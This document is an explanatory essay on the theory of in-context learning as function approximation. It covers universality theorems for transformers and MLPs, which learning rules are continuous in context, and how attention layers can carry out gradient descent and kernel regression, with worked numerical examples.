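# In-context learning as function approximation: what the theory proves and how well it describes language models

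## What does it mean to learn a function from a prompt?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a new task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, and the prompt is the text it is given to continue. The weights are the network's internal numbers, which developers set during pretraining, usually on a very large body of text. A handful of examples can be enough for the model to do a task that the prompt doesn't name. One theoretical account treats the examples as samples of an unknown function and the model as a learner that approximates this function.

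Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, give a short example:

maison → house, chat → cat, chien →

A capable model continues with "dog". Each complete pair is a demonstration. The last French word, whose partner is missing, is the query, and everything before it is the context. Nothing in the prompt mentions French or translation, so the model has only the pairs to go on. The same form works with numbers:

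1 → 3, 2 → 5, 4 → 9, 7 →

Most people will answer 15, because "double it and add one" fits all three pairs, but the function $2x + 1 + (x-1)(x-2)(x-4)$ fits them just as well and gives 105 at 7. Anyone who answers 15 is relying on some expectation about which functions are likely, and the theory needs a way to express such expectations. Researchers also use prompts of this kind to test language models. When each input consists of two to four numbers, the prompts in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) open with "You are a function approximator" and contain up to 49 demonstrations.

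The term "in-context learning" comes from Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. They described two nested loops. In the outer loop, pretraining, the model acquires a broad set of skills. The inner loop, which they called in-context learning, takes place while the trained model processes a single prompt. In their "few-shot" setting, GPT-3 typically received 10 to 100 demonstrations, with no updates to its weights.

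Brown and colleagues used the term "in-context learning" broadly, applying it even to a written instruction with no demonstrations. Theorists have since narrowed it, and *Nested Learning* (2025) objects that the formal versions cover only transformers trained to predict the next token. The function account needs demonstrations, so here in-context learning means learning from input-output pairs. In a footnote, Brown and colleagues also left open whether the model learns the task from scratch when it reads the prompt or recognizes a pattern from training. They meant the term to cover both.

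### The parts of a transformer

Most of the theory concerns the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer works on tokens, which in a language model are words or pieces of words, each converted into a vector (a list of numbers). In theoretical work, a token is often just a vector that holds an input, an output or both.

The network alternates between two operations. Attention lets tokens exchange information. For a token $x$ in a sequence $x_1, \dots, x_n$, one attention unit, or head, computes

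$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j V x_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{\exp\langle Qx, Kx_j\rangle}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} \exp\langle Qx, Kx_\ell\rangle},$$

leaving out a constant scaling factor inside the exponentials. $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are matrices of weights. The coefficients $a_j$ are positive and sum to one, so the result is a weighted average over the tokens, in which the tokens that match $x$ best count most. This is softmax attention. The layer adds the outputs of its heads, after a further linear map, to $x$. In models that generate text, each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens.

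The other operation is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a feed-forward network that transforms each token on its own. Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré (2024), in *Transformers are Universal In-context Learners*, therefore call the MLP "context-free" and attention an in-context map. Because the MLP doesn't combine information across tokens, information from the demonstrations can reach the query only through attention.

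### A definition of learning in context

Garg and colleagues turned the informal idea into a definition. It starts from a function class $\mathcal{F}$, for example all linear functions of 20 variables, and two probability distributions. One, $D_\mathcal{X}$, produces inputs. The other, $D_\mathcal{F}$, produces functions from the class. To make a prompt, one draws a function $f$ from $D_\mathcal{F}$ and then $k + 1$ independent inputs from $D_\mathcal{X}$. The prompt $P$ lists the first $k$ inputs, each followed by the value of $f$ there, and ends with the last input, $x_{\text{query}}$, without its output.

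A model $M$ can in-context learn the class $\mathcal{F}$ up to $\varepsilon$, with respect to these two distributions, if

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[\ell\big(M(P), f(x_{\text{query}})\big)\big] \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $\ell$ measures how far the prediction is from the truth, and $\mathbb{E}_P$ is the average over all the random draws that go into a prompt. Usually $\ell$ is the squared error, so the left side is the risk, the expected squared error of the prediction at the query. The distribution $D_\mathcal{F}$ acts as a prior over functions, specifying how likely each function in the class is before any demonstrations are seen. This prior represents the expectation behind the answer 15.

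An example shows how to interpret $\varepsilon$. Let $f(x) = w^\top x$, where the 20 entries of $w$ and of every input are independent draws from the standard normal distribution. A model that always outputs 0 has a risk of exactly 20, so it "learns" linear functions up to 20 without using the demonstrations at all. After $k$ noise-free demonstrations, with $k$ below 20, the demonstrations determine only the part of $w$ in the directions of the inputs seen so far. The best possible prediction uses that part and sets the rest to zero, for a risk of $20 - k$. With 20 or more demonstrations, the pairs determine $w$ completely and a risk of zero is possible. Saying only that a model learns linear functions in context therefore means little without the number of demonstrations and a rough idea of the risks of the best possible predictor and of one that ignores the demonstrations.

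The definition also averages over functions, so a model can satisfy it and still fail badly on functions that $D_\mathcal{F}$ makes rare. This is why Garg and colleagues speak of learning "most" functions in a class. In *Transformers Meet In-Context Learning*, Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025) set the harder goal of a single transformer with small risk for each function in the class, and they allow random noise in the demonstrations' outputs.

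As Garg and colleagues point out, the ability to learn a class in context is a property of the model $M$ alone, regardless of how $M$ was produced. The definition includes no training, and $M$ enters the inequality only as a rule that takes a prompt and returns a prediction. An ordinary computer program that reads the pairs, fits a line by least squares and evaluates it at the query would meet the definition for linear functions without any training. A transformer with weights worked out by hand could also meet it, as could one trained on millions of sampled prompts.

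This definition does not settle Brown and colleagues' question. If the class has only ten functions, a model could store all ten and use the demonstrations only to pick the right one, and its risk might be zero. Whether to call that "learning" is a matter of taste. Bayesian accounts lean towards this picture. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) describes the model as inferring a hidden concept that the demonstrations share. A stored list is not enough for a class as large as all linear functions in 20 dimensions, because almost every test function is new. Garg and colleagues report that transformers trained on such prompts still performed nearly as well as least squares.

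### The task and the map that solves it

Learning a function from a prompt involves two functions that are easy to confuse. The task $f$ maps an input to an output, such as *chien* to *dog* or 7 to 15, and the model $M$ maps a whole prompt to a prediction. For word tasks, *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) writes $g_t$ for the mapping from words to words that defines task $t$, and $f_\theta$ for the language model, which maps a prompt to probabilities for the next token.

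When the demonstrations are fixed and only the query varies, the model's prediction is a function of the query alone, $\hat f(x) = M(\text{context}, x)$. If in-context learning has worked, $\hat f$ is close to $f$. With other demonstrations, the same $M$ yields a different $\hat f$. Garg and colleagues studied their trained transformers by moving the query along a line while keeping the demonstrations fixed.

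In ordinary supervised learning, training changes the weights until the network computes $f$, and a new task requires new weights. During in-context learning, the weights stay fixed and the context determines which function the model computes. *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) notes that the model must therefore generalize to new tasks as well as to new data points, since each prompt has its own rule. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) writes the in-context predictor as a map with two arguments, a distribution of demonstrations and a query. Because the context is written as a distribution, the order of the demonstrations cannot affect the prediction. This is reasonable for independent samples of a function, but it idealizes a language model, which reads its prompt from left to right.

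### The classical approximation theorem

The idea that neural networks approximate functions is much older than the transformer. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, studied networks with one hidden layer, which compute sums of the form

$$G(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \alpha_j\, \sigma(y_j^\top x + \theta_j).$$

The input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1, and the $\alpha_j$, $y_j$ and $\theta_j$ are the weights. The function $\sigma$ is continuous and the same for every term, and $\sigma(t)$ tends to 0 as $t \to -\infty$ and to 1 as $t \to \infty$. Cybenko proved that for every continuous function $f$ of such inputs and every $\varepsilon > 0$, some sum of this form stays within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ at every point. A family of models has the universal approximation property if it can approximate every function in a broad class as closely as one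 likes.

Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) proved the same result by a different method in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, and their proof also covers a $\sigma$ with jumps. Leshno later showed that a continuous $\sigma$ works if and only if it is not a polynomial, as *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) explains. A polynomial $\sigma$ of degree 3, for example, fails because any sum of such terms, however many, is also a polynomial of degree at most 3.

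The theorem sets no limit on the number of terms $N$ or the size of the weights, and Cybenko's proof doesn't show how to find them. The proof is by contradiction. If the sums failed to come close to some continuous function, there would be a nonzero signed measure (a way of assigning positive and negative mass to the inputs) against which every term integrates to zero. Cybenko showed that no such measure exists, so suitable weights must exist. He wrote that "we have focused only on existence", and he suspected that most approximation problems would need astronomical numbers of terms.

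### Three claims under one word

The classical universal approximation theorem guarantees that some network approximates a given function $f$, but another function may need another network. *Adaptivity Under Realizability Constraints* (2026) describes the step from single tasks to families of tasks as only partially explored for in-context learning. Papers that take this step use the word "universal" for three different claims.

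Furuya and colleagues prove that transformers can approximately represent any map from a context and a query to an output, provided the map is continuous in a suitable sense. For each such map and each margin of error, a single transformer stays within the margin for all contexts and queries from a bounded region, whatever the number of tokens. The map need not have anything to do with learning. It could ignore the context entirely or return the average of all the tokens.

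Li and colleagues use "universal" to describe a learner. They fix a class of functions and construct one transformer, whose weights depend on the class but not on the particular task. Given noisy demonstrations of any function in the class, this transformer has to predict the output at the query with small risk. Two separate networks, one that doubles numbers and one that squares them, would satisfy the classical theorem. Here a single network has to do both and infer from the demonstrations which function to apply.

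The third claim is about control. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) shows that a one-layer transformer with random, untrained weights can be prompted to approximate any function in a certain class of smooth functions. For each such function, there is almost surely a soft prompt, made of freely chosen vectors instead of words, that makes the transformer do this. The prompt depends on the function and the weights, but not on the query.

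The claims are related but not equivalent. If somebody has a good learning rule for a class, and the rule is continuous in Furuya and colleagues' sense, their theorem gives a transformer that imitates the rule, but it does not give the rule itself. A transformer that learns every function in a class from samples can also be controlled by prompts, at least on average over queries. If its risk is small on average over random demonstrations, some particular set of demonstrations must do at least that well. But a transformer that prompts can control need not learn from samples. Hsu and Lai build their soft prompts from samples of the function, but somebody who knows the network's weights has to solve systems of linear equations to turn those samples into prompt vectors. Part of the learning therefore happens outside the transformer, before it sees the prompt, which is not the case when a user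 just types in a few pairs.

### Existence, training and description

All three claims are about what some choice of weights or prompt can do, not whether training arrives at such weights. The papers that prove these theorems mostly acknowledge this. *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths* (2026) calls its results "expressivity guarantees, not guarantees of learning". Abbasi and Hooshmand's survey, *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), found that universality guarantees are "often existential and silent on optimization". Hsu and Lai make the same criticism of earlier theorems on prompting, which rely on particular weights that training may never find or even come near. They avoid that problem by using random weights, but then the right prompt has to be found instead.

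An existence theorem is useful partly because it narrows down the explanations for failure. Hornik and colleagues concluded that if a feed-forward network does badly in an application, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or the lack of a definite relation between input and output. A similar argument applies to a transformer that fails to learn linear functions from its prompt. Once someone has shown that some weights of the same size and shape succeed, we can rule out the architecture as the cause. To show that training finds such weights, we also need a mathematical analysis of the training process or an experiment.

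Even a successful experiment of that sort does not describe a language model. Garg and colleagues trained their transformers from scratch only on sampled prompts of the form $x_1, f(x_1), x_2, f(x_2)$ and so on, whereas language models learn from text. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) names this mismatch as a weakness of the existing theory and adds that real prompts are often unstructured and may contain no example outputs, as when a user asks for a translation. A model's outputs alone also cannot show whether it solves least squares by a direct formula or by many small steps of gradient descent started from zero, if it uses either, because both methods end at the same prediction.

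Another obstacle is that nobody knows how to write down a language model's prior over functions, which is implicit in its pretraining text. In the definition, somebody chooses the prior $D_\mathcal{F}$ and can compute the best achievable risk from it. Experimenters testing a language model have to supply their own distribution, and a model that scores poorly on it may be a poor learner, or a good learner whose pretraining favored different functions.

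## Can a transformer represent every continuous function of its context?

Furuya and colleagues proved that a transformer can represent every continuous function of its context if the tokens stay in a bounded region and "continuous" is defined in a particular way. Some familiar learning rules are not continuous in this sense, which limits what the theorem tells us about in-context learning.

### Contexts as distributions

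Five demonstrations and fifty demonstrations are inputs of different sizes, so it isn't obvious what it would mean for one function to be continuous across both. Furuya and colleagues treat a context as a probability distribution over tokens. The tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ become

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_{x_i},$$

where $\delta_{x_i}$ is one unit of mass at the point $x_i$. In a regression task, each token is a pair $(u, v)$ of an input and its output.

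Attention fits this description because it only computes weighted averages. For a query $x$, the average becomes an integral,

$$\int \frac{\exp\langle Qx, Ky\rangle}{\int \exp\langle Qx, Kz\rangle\, d\mu(z)}\, V y \, d\mu(y).$$

For a finite list of tokens this is the same quantity as before, and it also makes sense for infinitely many.

The Wasserstein distance measures how close two contexts are. It is the least work needed to turn one context's distribution of tokens into the other's, where work is the mass moved times the distance it travels. Suppose one context contains the tokens 0 and 1, and another contains 0, 1 and 1. The first has half its mass at each point, while the second has one third at 0 and two thirds at 1. Moving one sixth of the mass from 0 to 1 turns the first into the second, so they are 1/6 apart. A map from contexts and queries to outputs is continuous if small changes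 in the query and in the context, as measured by this distance, cause only small changes in the output.

In its main form, the theorem assumes that every token can attend to every other. It concerns a closed and bounded set $\Omega$ of tokens with $d$ coordinates, and a continuous map $\Lambda$ that takes a distribution on $\Omega$ and a query in $\Omega$ to $d'$ numbers. For every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a transformer $T$ with

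$$|T(\mu, x) - \Lambda(\mu, x)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } \mu \text{ and } x.$$

Inside the transformer, tokens need at most $d + 3d'$ coordinates and each layer needs at most $d'$ heads. Only the number of layers and the size of the MLPs may have to grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. For linear functions of 20 variables, a demonstration has 21 coordinates and the prediction is one number, so 24 coordinates per token and one head per layer are enough for any precision. Furuya and colleagues note that in a 2019 universality theorem by Chulhee Yun and colleagues, the token dimension had to grow with the length of the context.

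The theorem is about the output at one query. A transformer also moves all the tokens of the context at once, which turns one distribution into another, and universality is harder to achieve for that operation. Without position information, a transformer gives two tokens at the same point the same output, so it cannot separate them. *Transformers through the lens of support-preserving maps between measures* (2025) characterizes exactly which maps between distributions such transformers can represent. According to *Universal Approximation of Measure-to-Measure Operators by Pushforwards* (2026), universality fails in general if the inputs may contain point masses, as every finite prompt does, but this problem does not arise when the transformer only has to predict a single output.

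### How the proof works

The proof starts from a very small network. It projects every token $y$ to a single number, $s(y) = \langle a, y\rangle + b$, and applies one attention head to these numbers:

$$\gamma(\mu, x) = s(x) + v \int \frac{e^{c\, s(x) s(y)}}{\int e^{c\, s(x) s(z)}\, d\mu(z)}\, s(y)\, d\mu(y).$$

Varying the vector $a$ and the numbers $b$, $c$ and $v$ gives a family of functions. Furuya and colleagues then use the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. By this theorem, if a family of continuous functions on a compact (roughly, closed and bounded) space contains a constant and separates points, then sums of products of its members can approximate every continuous function on that space. A family separates points if, for any two different inputs, some function in it has different values. Polynomials are the classic example, since they are sums of products of $x$ and constants.

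Setting $v = 0$ leaves only $s(x)$, and some choice of $a$ makes it differ between two distinct queries. To separate two contexts for a given query, one can choose $b$ so that $s(x) = 1$. Up to irrelevant constants, the head then computes a tilted mean of the projected tokens, in which larger values get exponentially more weight if $c$ is positive. The tilt is needed because an untilted average cannot distinguish contexts with the same mean, such as {0, 2} and {1, 1}. With $c = 1$, the tilted mean of {0, 2} is $2e^2/(1+e^2)$, or about 1.76, while that of {1, 1} is still 1.

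The tilted means for all values of $c$ determine the mean, the mean square and every higher moment of the projected tokens. When the tokens lie in a bounded region, these moments determine their distribution along the direction $a$. The distributions along all directions determine $\mu$, a fact that CT scans also rely on.

The last step is to build the sums of products with a transformer. Attention layers can't multiply their outputs together directly, so the construction builds each product one factor per layer. Each token carries four blocks of numbers: the original token, the current factor, a running product and a running sum. The original token takes $d$ coordinates and the other blocks take $d'$ each, for a total of $d + 3d'$. In each layer, attention computes a new factor and an MLP multiplies it into the running product. When a product is complete, the MLP adds it to the sum and resets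 the running product to 1. For $N$ products of $T$ factors each, this takes $NT + 2$ layers.

The construction is the same for every continuous map $\Lambda$. If $\Lambda$ is a regression rule, the resulting transformer reproduces its predictions, but no layer has to perform a recognizable regression step.

### No bound on size

The proof gives no bound on $N$ or $T$, because the Stone–Weierstrass theorem only guarantees that suitable sums exist. Furuya and colleagues call their result "non-quantitative" and explain why a bound is hard to get. An MLP can approximately multiply two numbers if they lie in a known range, and the size it needs depends on that range. The range depends in turn on the weights of the small attention networks, which the proof doesn't specify. The proof also gives no advance bound on how large the tokens become as they pass through the layers.

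For a reader who wants to know what a practical transformer can do, I would count this as the most serious limit.

Under the theorem, approximating a given rule to a given precision could require more layers than anyone could build. The proof also leaves out normalization layers and rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding word order.

Bounds are available for narrower problems. *Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory* (2026) studies a recall task in which the query picks out one component of a mixed context and the output depends on that component. A transformer of depth two is enough for this task. Its error falls with the number of training samples at essentially the best possible rate, though that rate is slower than any fixed power of the sample size.

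### Attention that only looks back

Models that generate text use causal attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the order of the context matters. To handle this, Furuya and colleagues attach a time between 0 and 1 to each token, which makes a context a distribution over token-time pairs. They obtain the same approximation result with the same dimensions, but under extra conditions.

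The output at time $t$ may depend only on tokens up to $t$. The map must also be "identifiable", which means that if no token arrives between two times, the output for a given query is the same at both. This condition is necessary because causal transformers satisfy it, and so does every map they can approximate uniformly.

The causal theorem also requires that the distribution of tokens change over time at a rate of at most $C$ and that at least a share $\sigma$ of the mass sit at time 0. Any finite prompt that starts at time 0 and has distinct times meets these conditions for some $C$ and $\sigma$, but the transformer depends on the values chosen. If all $n$ tokens have equal weight and distinct times, only $1/n$ of the mass is at time 0, so a fixed $\sigma$ allows at most $1/\sigma$ tokens. A fixed $C$ is also a problem for independent demonstrations, whose values jump however close together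 they are in time. For ordinary prompts, the theorem therefore gives a transformer for each maximum length, not one for all lengths.

### Which learning rules are continuous?

Furuya and colleagues apply their theorem for unrestricted attention to ridge regression, which fits a linear function while penalizing large coefficients. For outputs that are single numbers, the rule minimizes the average squared error plus $\lambda\|w\|^2$, and the solution is

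$$w(\mu) = \Big(\int uu^\top d\mu + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} \int v u \, d\mu.$$

Both integrals vary continuously with the context, and a positive $\lambda$ keeps the inverse bounded. So one transformer can approximate this rule to any desired precision, for any number of demonstrations.

The argument fails when $\lambda = 0$. Minimum-norm least squares chooses the smallest $w$ among those that fit the demonstrations best. Consider one context with the single demonstration $(\eta, \eta)$ and another with $(\eta, -\eta)$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number. The contexts are only $2\eta$ apart, but the fitted slopes are 1 and −1, and so are the predictions at the query 1. A transformer of this kind is continuous at any depth, so for small enough $\eta$ it gives nearly the same output for both contexts and misses at least one of the predictions by about 1 or more.

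This failure does not occur if the inputs are well spread out in every direction, so that the smallest eigenvalue of $\int uu^\top d\mu$ stays above some positive bound. Least squares is then continuous and the theorem applies. Even when the failure does occur, a transformer can have a small risk despite large errors on a few rare contexts, because risk is an average over prompts.

The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the output of the demonstration closest to the query, is discontinuous in both the query and the context. With demonstrations (0, 0) and (1, 1), the prediction jumps from 0 to 1 as the query passes 1/2. Replacing one of 1,000 copies of (0, 0) with (1, 1) moves only a thousandth of the context's mass, but it changes the prediction at the query 1 from 0 to 1. A smoothed rule, which averages all the outputs with weights $\exp(-|x - x_j|^2/h)$ for a fixed width $h$, is continuous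 and closely resembles softmax attention.

The example with 1,000 demonstrations reflects a restriction on these transformers. *Any-Dimensional Learning by Sampling* (2026) shows that a random sample of about $1/\delta^2$ tokens, up to a constant factor, is enough to compute such a transformer's output to accuracy $\delta$ with high probability, however long the context is. The constant depends on the architecture and the weights. Large weights can make a single token stand out in a prompt of moderate length, but no fixed weights can do so at every length. A benefit of this insensitivity is that if two of these transformers agree closely on all contexts of up to $n$ tokens, their disagreement on longer contexts can be larger by at most a constant times $1/\sqrt{n}$.

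Engineers may also want to limit how fast a model's output can change as its input changes, for instance so that small edits to a prompt don't have large effects. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) proves that transformers built with such a limit can still approximate every function that has a single numerical output and satisfies the same limit.

### Counting the demonstrations

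Without position information, a context and the same context written twice are the same distribution. Every token appears twice as often, but its share of the total stays the same, and so does every attention average. A rule that gives more confident predictions when the same evidence is repeated is therefore not a function of $\mu$, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

The usual form of ridge regression is such a rule, because it adds the penalty to the sum of the squared errors rather than to their average. If the penalty is 1 and the context consists of $n$ copies of the demonstration (1, 1), the fitted slope is $n/(n+1)$, which is 1/2 for one copy, 2/3 for two and 10/11 for ten. If the penalty is added to the average instead, the slope is 1/2 for every $n$. Furuya and colleagues first write the problem with a sum and then with an integral, which changes the rule because a penalty of $\lambda$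 on the sum is equivalent to a penalty of $\lambda/n$ on the average.

The difference matters for in-context learning because the theorem, applied to demonstrations alone, does not cover the best way to learn noisy linear functions when the number of demonstrations varies. Suppose the coefficients of a linear function have independent normal distributions with mean zero and equal variance, and the outputs contain normal noise. The predictor with the lowest possible risk, called the Bayes-optimal predictor, is then ridge regression with a fixed penalty added to the sum of squared errors. A predictor that depends only on $\mu$ cannot use the number of examples, but it can still improve with fresh examples, since these bring $\mu$ closer to the true distribution of inputs and outputs.

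Adding exactly one start marker to every prompt solves much of the problem, because the marker's share of the mass is $1/(n+1)$, which determines $n$. The usual ridge rule is then continuous on contexts up to any chosen maximum length, so the theorem applies there. The theorem still doesn't give one transformer for all lengths, because the effective penalty $\lambda/n$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows and the difficulty with least squares returns.

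### MLPs are universal too

If the number of demonstrations is fixed, approximating continuous functions of the context does not require attention. The prompt is then a single vector, and by Cybenko's theorem an MLP can approximate any continuous function of it on a bounded region. Kratsios and Furuya (2025), in *Is In-Context Universality Enough?*, extended the comparison between MLPs and transformers to contexts treated as distributions over tokens. Their MLP receives the query and $N$ different tokens with their frequencies, which are multiples of $1/C$, where $C$ is the length of the context window. Its activation functions are partly trainable, so a unit can, for example, set negative numbers to zero (the standard ReLU function) or pass its input on unchanged.

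They proved that such MLPs can approximate any uniformly continuous map from contexts and queries to outputs. The proof uses a finite set of landmarks, each a context with a query, chosen so that every possible input lies near one of them. ReLU networks can compute the Wasserstein distance between finite contexts exactly, so the MLP can find a nearby landmark and return the map's value there. The network is in effect a lookup table, so we can infer very little about learning from the fact that a model is universal in context.

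Kratsios and Furuya conclude that universality cannot explain why transformers do better than MLPs in practice. They suggest that the advantage comes from inductive bias (an architecture's tendency to favor some solutions over others) or from more stable training. Their argument about universality is convincing, but the two theorems are not quite equivalent. The MLP's approximation may fail on a small part of the possible inputs, whereas Furuya and colleagues' bound holds everywhere. The MLP also works only for a fixed window, while one transformer with unrestricted attention covers every length. Kratsios and Furuya regard unlimited length as an idealization, since every real language model has a finite window.

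Their result does bound the network's size, but the bounds are enormous. For ten different tokens that each appear once, the width bound includes the factor $10! \cdot 10^{18}$, which is more than $10^{24}$. This is only an upper bound, so much smaller networks may be enough. Kratsios and Furuya also show how to convert any of their MLPs into a transformer of the same depth and width with at most twice as many nonzero weights, so a similar bound holds for transformers. Neither result shows which architecture needs fewer weights for a given learning rule.

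### MLPs that learn in context

Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, tested whether training can produce MLPs that learn from a prompt. They compared plain MLPs, transformers and MLP-Mixers at equal training compute. A Mixer alternates between MLPs that work across tokens and MLPs that work within each token, and it has no attention.

In the regression task, the inputs had eight coordinates and the outputs were a linear function of them plus noise, with new coefficients for every prompt. Given enough compute, all three architectures came close to the error of the best ridge regression. With less compute, transformers did somewhat better. The plain MLP performed poorly on long prompts, and beyond 26 demonstrations it failed to learn in context, doing about as well as a model that always answers zero. The Mixer stayed near the optimum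 even for very long contexts, so they don't require attention.

Tong and Pehlevan also trained models on a limited pool of coefficient vectors. With a small pool, all three architectures memorized the vectors and used the demonstrations to choose among them. With a larger pool, they learned a solution that also worked for new vectors, and transformers did so at a somewhat smaller pool size than the MLP-based models.

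For classification, the inputs came from 2,048 clusters with 32 possible labels. Each prompt had eight labelled examples, four from each of two clusters, and the query came from one of these clusters. All three architectures reached a loss near zero with enough compute, and at low compute the plain MLPs did slightly better than transformers. Longer prompts did not particularly hurt the MLPs' performance on this task, which suggests that length alone did not cause their failure in regression.

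MLPs did even better on tasks adapted from psychology. In one, the model received five points on a circle and had to pick the one closest to a query point. The plain MLP reached a lower loss than the transformer with less compute. It also kept working when the circle's radius changed after training, while the transformer's performance quickly fell. But when the training prompts had listed the points in order around the circle, both models failed on prompts that scrambled the order.

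These experiments show that in-context learning on small synthetic tasks doesn't require attention, but not that an MLP could replace the transformer in a language model. The models had an unlimited supply of fresh training data, which Tong and Pehlevan expect to favor MLPs, and the inputs were short vectors in a fixed format. In ordinary text, demonstrations vary in length and the relevant words can appear almost anywhere. A plain MLP has separate weights for each position, so it may have to learn the same pattern separately at many positions, whereas attention applies the same weights at every position. Tong and Pehlevan did not test language, and they leave open how the architectures compare at scale on real tasks.

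## How can attention carry out a learning algorithm?

The universality theorems guarantee that suitable weights exist for any continuous rule, but the layers they build need not resemble any learning method. Other researchers start with an algorithm that statisticians already use, such as gradient descent, and write down attention weights that carry it out on the demonstrations.

### One layer, one gradient step

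Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a single linear attention layer can take one step of gradient descent. Gradient descent fits a model by repeatedly moving its coefficients in the direction that lowers the error fastest. For a linear function $w^\top x$ and $n$ demonstrations $(x_i, y_i)$, let the error be

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n (w^\top x_i - y_i)^2.$$

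One step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the coefficients by

$$\Delta w = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i - w^\top x_i)\, x_i.$$

If $w$ starts at zero, the prediction at a query $x$ after this step is

$$\hat y = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i \,(x_i^\top x).$$

Linear attention computes sums of this form. It weights each demonstration's value by how well the demonstration matches the query, then adds the results, without the exponentials and normalization of softmax attention. Each demonstration token holds a pair $(x_i, y_i)$, and the query token holds $(x, 0)$. The matrices $Q$ and $K$ keep the input and discard the output, so the score is $x_i^\top x$. The matrix $V$ keeps only the output and multiplies it by $\eta/n$. The layer then adds the sum to the query token, which replaces the 0 with the prediction. In the original construction, the prediction has a minus sign, which the last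 layer removes. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues developed the same idea in parallel, but used several layers with MLPs for a single gradient step.

With the demonstrations (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → −1 and $\eta = 2$, the factor $\eta/n$ is 1. At the query (3, 1) the scores are 3 and 1, and the prediction is $2\cdot 3 - 1\cdot 1 = 5$. These pairs come from the function $2x_1 - x_2$, so 5 is correct.

If we replace (0, 1) → −1 with (1, 1) → 1, which comes from the same function, the scores become 3 and 4. The layer then predicts $2\cdot 3 + 1\cdot 4 = 10$, twice the right answer.

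The error arises because the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) overlap. The gradient step adds up $y_i x_i$ as if each input told us about a separate part of the function, which gives the coefficients (3, 1) instead of (2, −1). Least squares corrects for the overlap with the inverse of a matrix $G$:

$$w = G^{-1}\sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad G = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top.$$

For the perpendicular inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), $G$ is the identity matrix and there is nothing to correct. For the overlapping inputs,

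$$G^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2\end{pmatrix},$$

which turns (3, 1) into (2, −1). Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, blame the weak performance of linear attention in sequence models on the same omission: it ignores correlations between tokens.

### More steps, or better ones

A second layer can take a second step because the first layer updates the demonstrations as well as the query. The first layer subtracts the current prediction at each $x_i$ from $y_i$, leaving a residual. The next layer fits these residuals and adds its contribution to the prediction. This works exactly only if the query token doesn't count as a demonstration, so von Oswald and colleagues leave it out of the keys and values.

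With overlapping inputs, repeating the step at $\eta = 2$ moves the predictions at (3, 1) further and further from the correct answer, 5. They run 10, −5, 20. At $\eta = 1$ they run 5, 3.75, 4.38, 4.38, 4.53, and then climb slowly towards 5, reaching 4.83 after ten steps and 4.98 after twenty. The correct answer after one step is a coincidence, since one step at the same learning rate gives 2.5 with the perpendicular inputs.

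Preconditioning, which multiplies the gradient by a matrix before each step, can speed up gradient descent. *Transformers Learn to Implement Preconditioned Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) proves that the best single linear attention layer for random linear regression problems takes one preconditioned step. The matrix depends on the distribution of the inputs and on how much the data vary from prompt to prompt. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) shows that a plain gradient step is best when the inputs have a standard normal distribution, because they then vary equally in every direction.

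A matrix stored in the weights can only correct for correlations that are typical of the inputs. The perpendicular demonstrations need the identity matrix and the overlapping ones need their own $G^{-1}$, so no fixed matrix works for both sets on every function. The network has to compute the correction from the prompt. Von Oswald and colleagues describe one way to do this, in which attention layers also transform the inputs, using their correlations in that prompt, so that later gradient steps converge faster.

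Newton's method uses the inverse itself. An iterative version starts from a rough guess $M$ for $G^{-1}$ and repeatedly replaces it with $2M - MGM$, which needs only multiplications. Each round squares the error. If $M$ starts at half the identity matrix, $k$ rounds give the same prediction as $2^k$ gradient steps at $\eta = 1$ in our example, so five rounds match 32 steps and predict 4.998. Li and colleagues cite several papers that construct transformers for Newton's method.

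### Softmax attention as a weighted average

Practical language models mostly use softmax attention, which can also imitate linear attention at the cost of extra layers. Ching, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers*, do it with two softmax layers followed by a number of feed-forward layers that grows with $\log n$. But a single softmax layer already performs a learning method of its own, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which dates from 1964. This is the smoothed version of the nearest-neighbour rule,

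$$\hat f(x) = \frac{\sum_i y_i \exp(-\|x - x_i\|^2/2h^2)}{\sum_i \exp(-\|x - x_i\|^2/2h^2)},$$

where the bandwidth $h$ determines how quickly a demonstration loses influence with distance. The weighting function is called a kernel, and this one is Gaussian.

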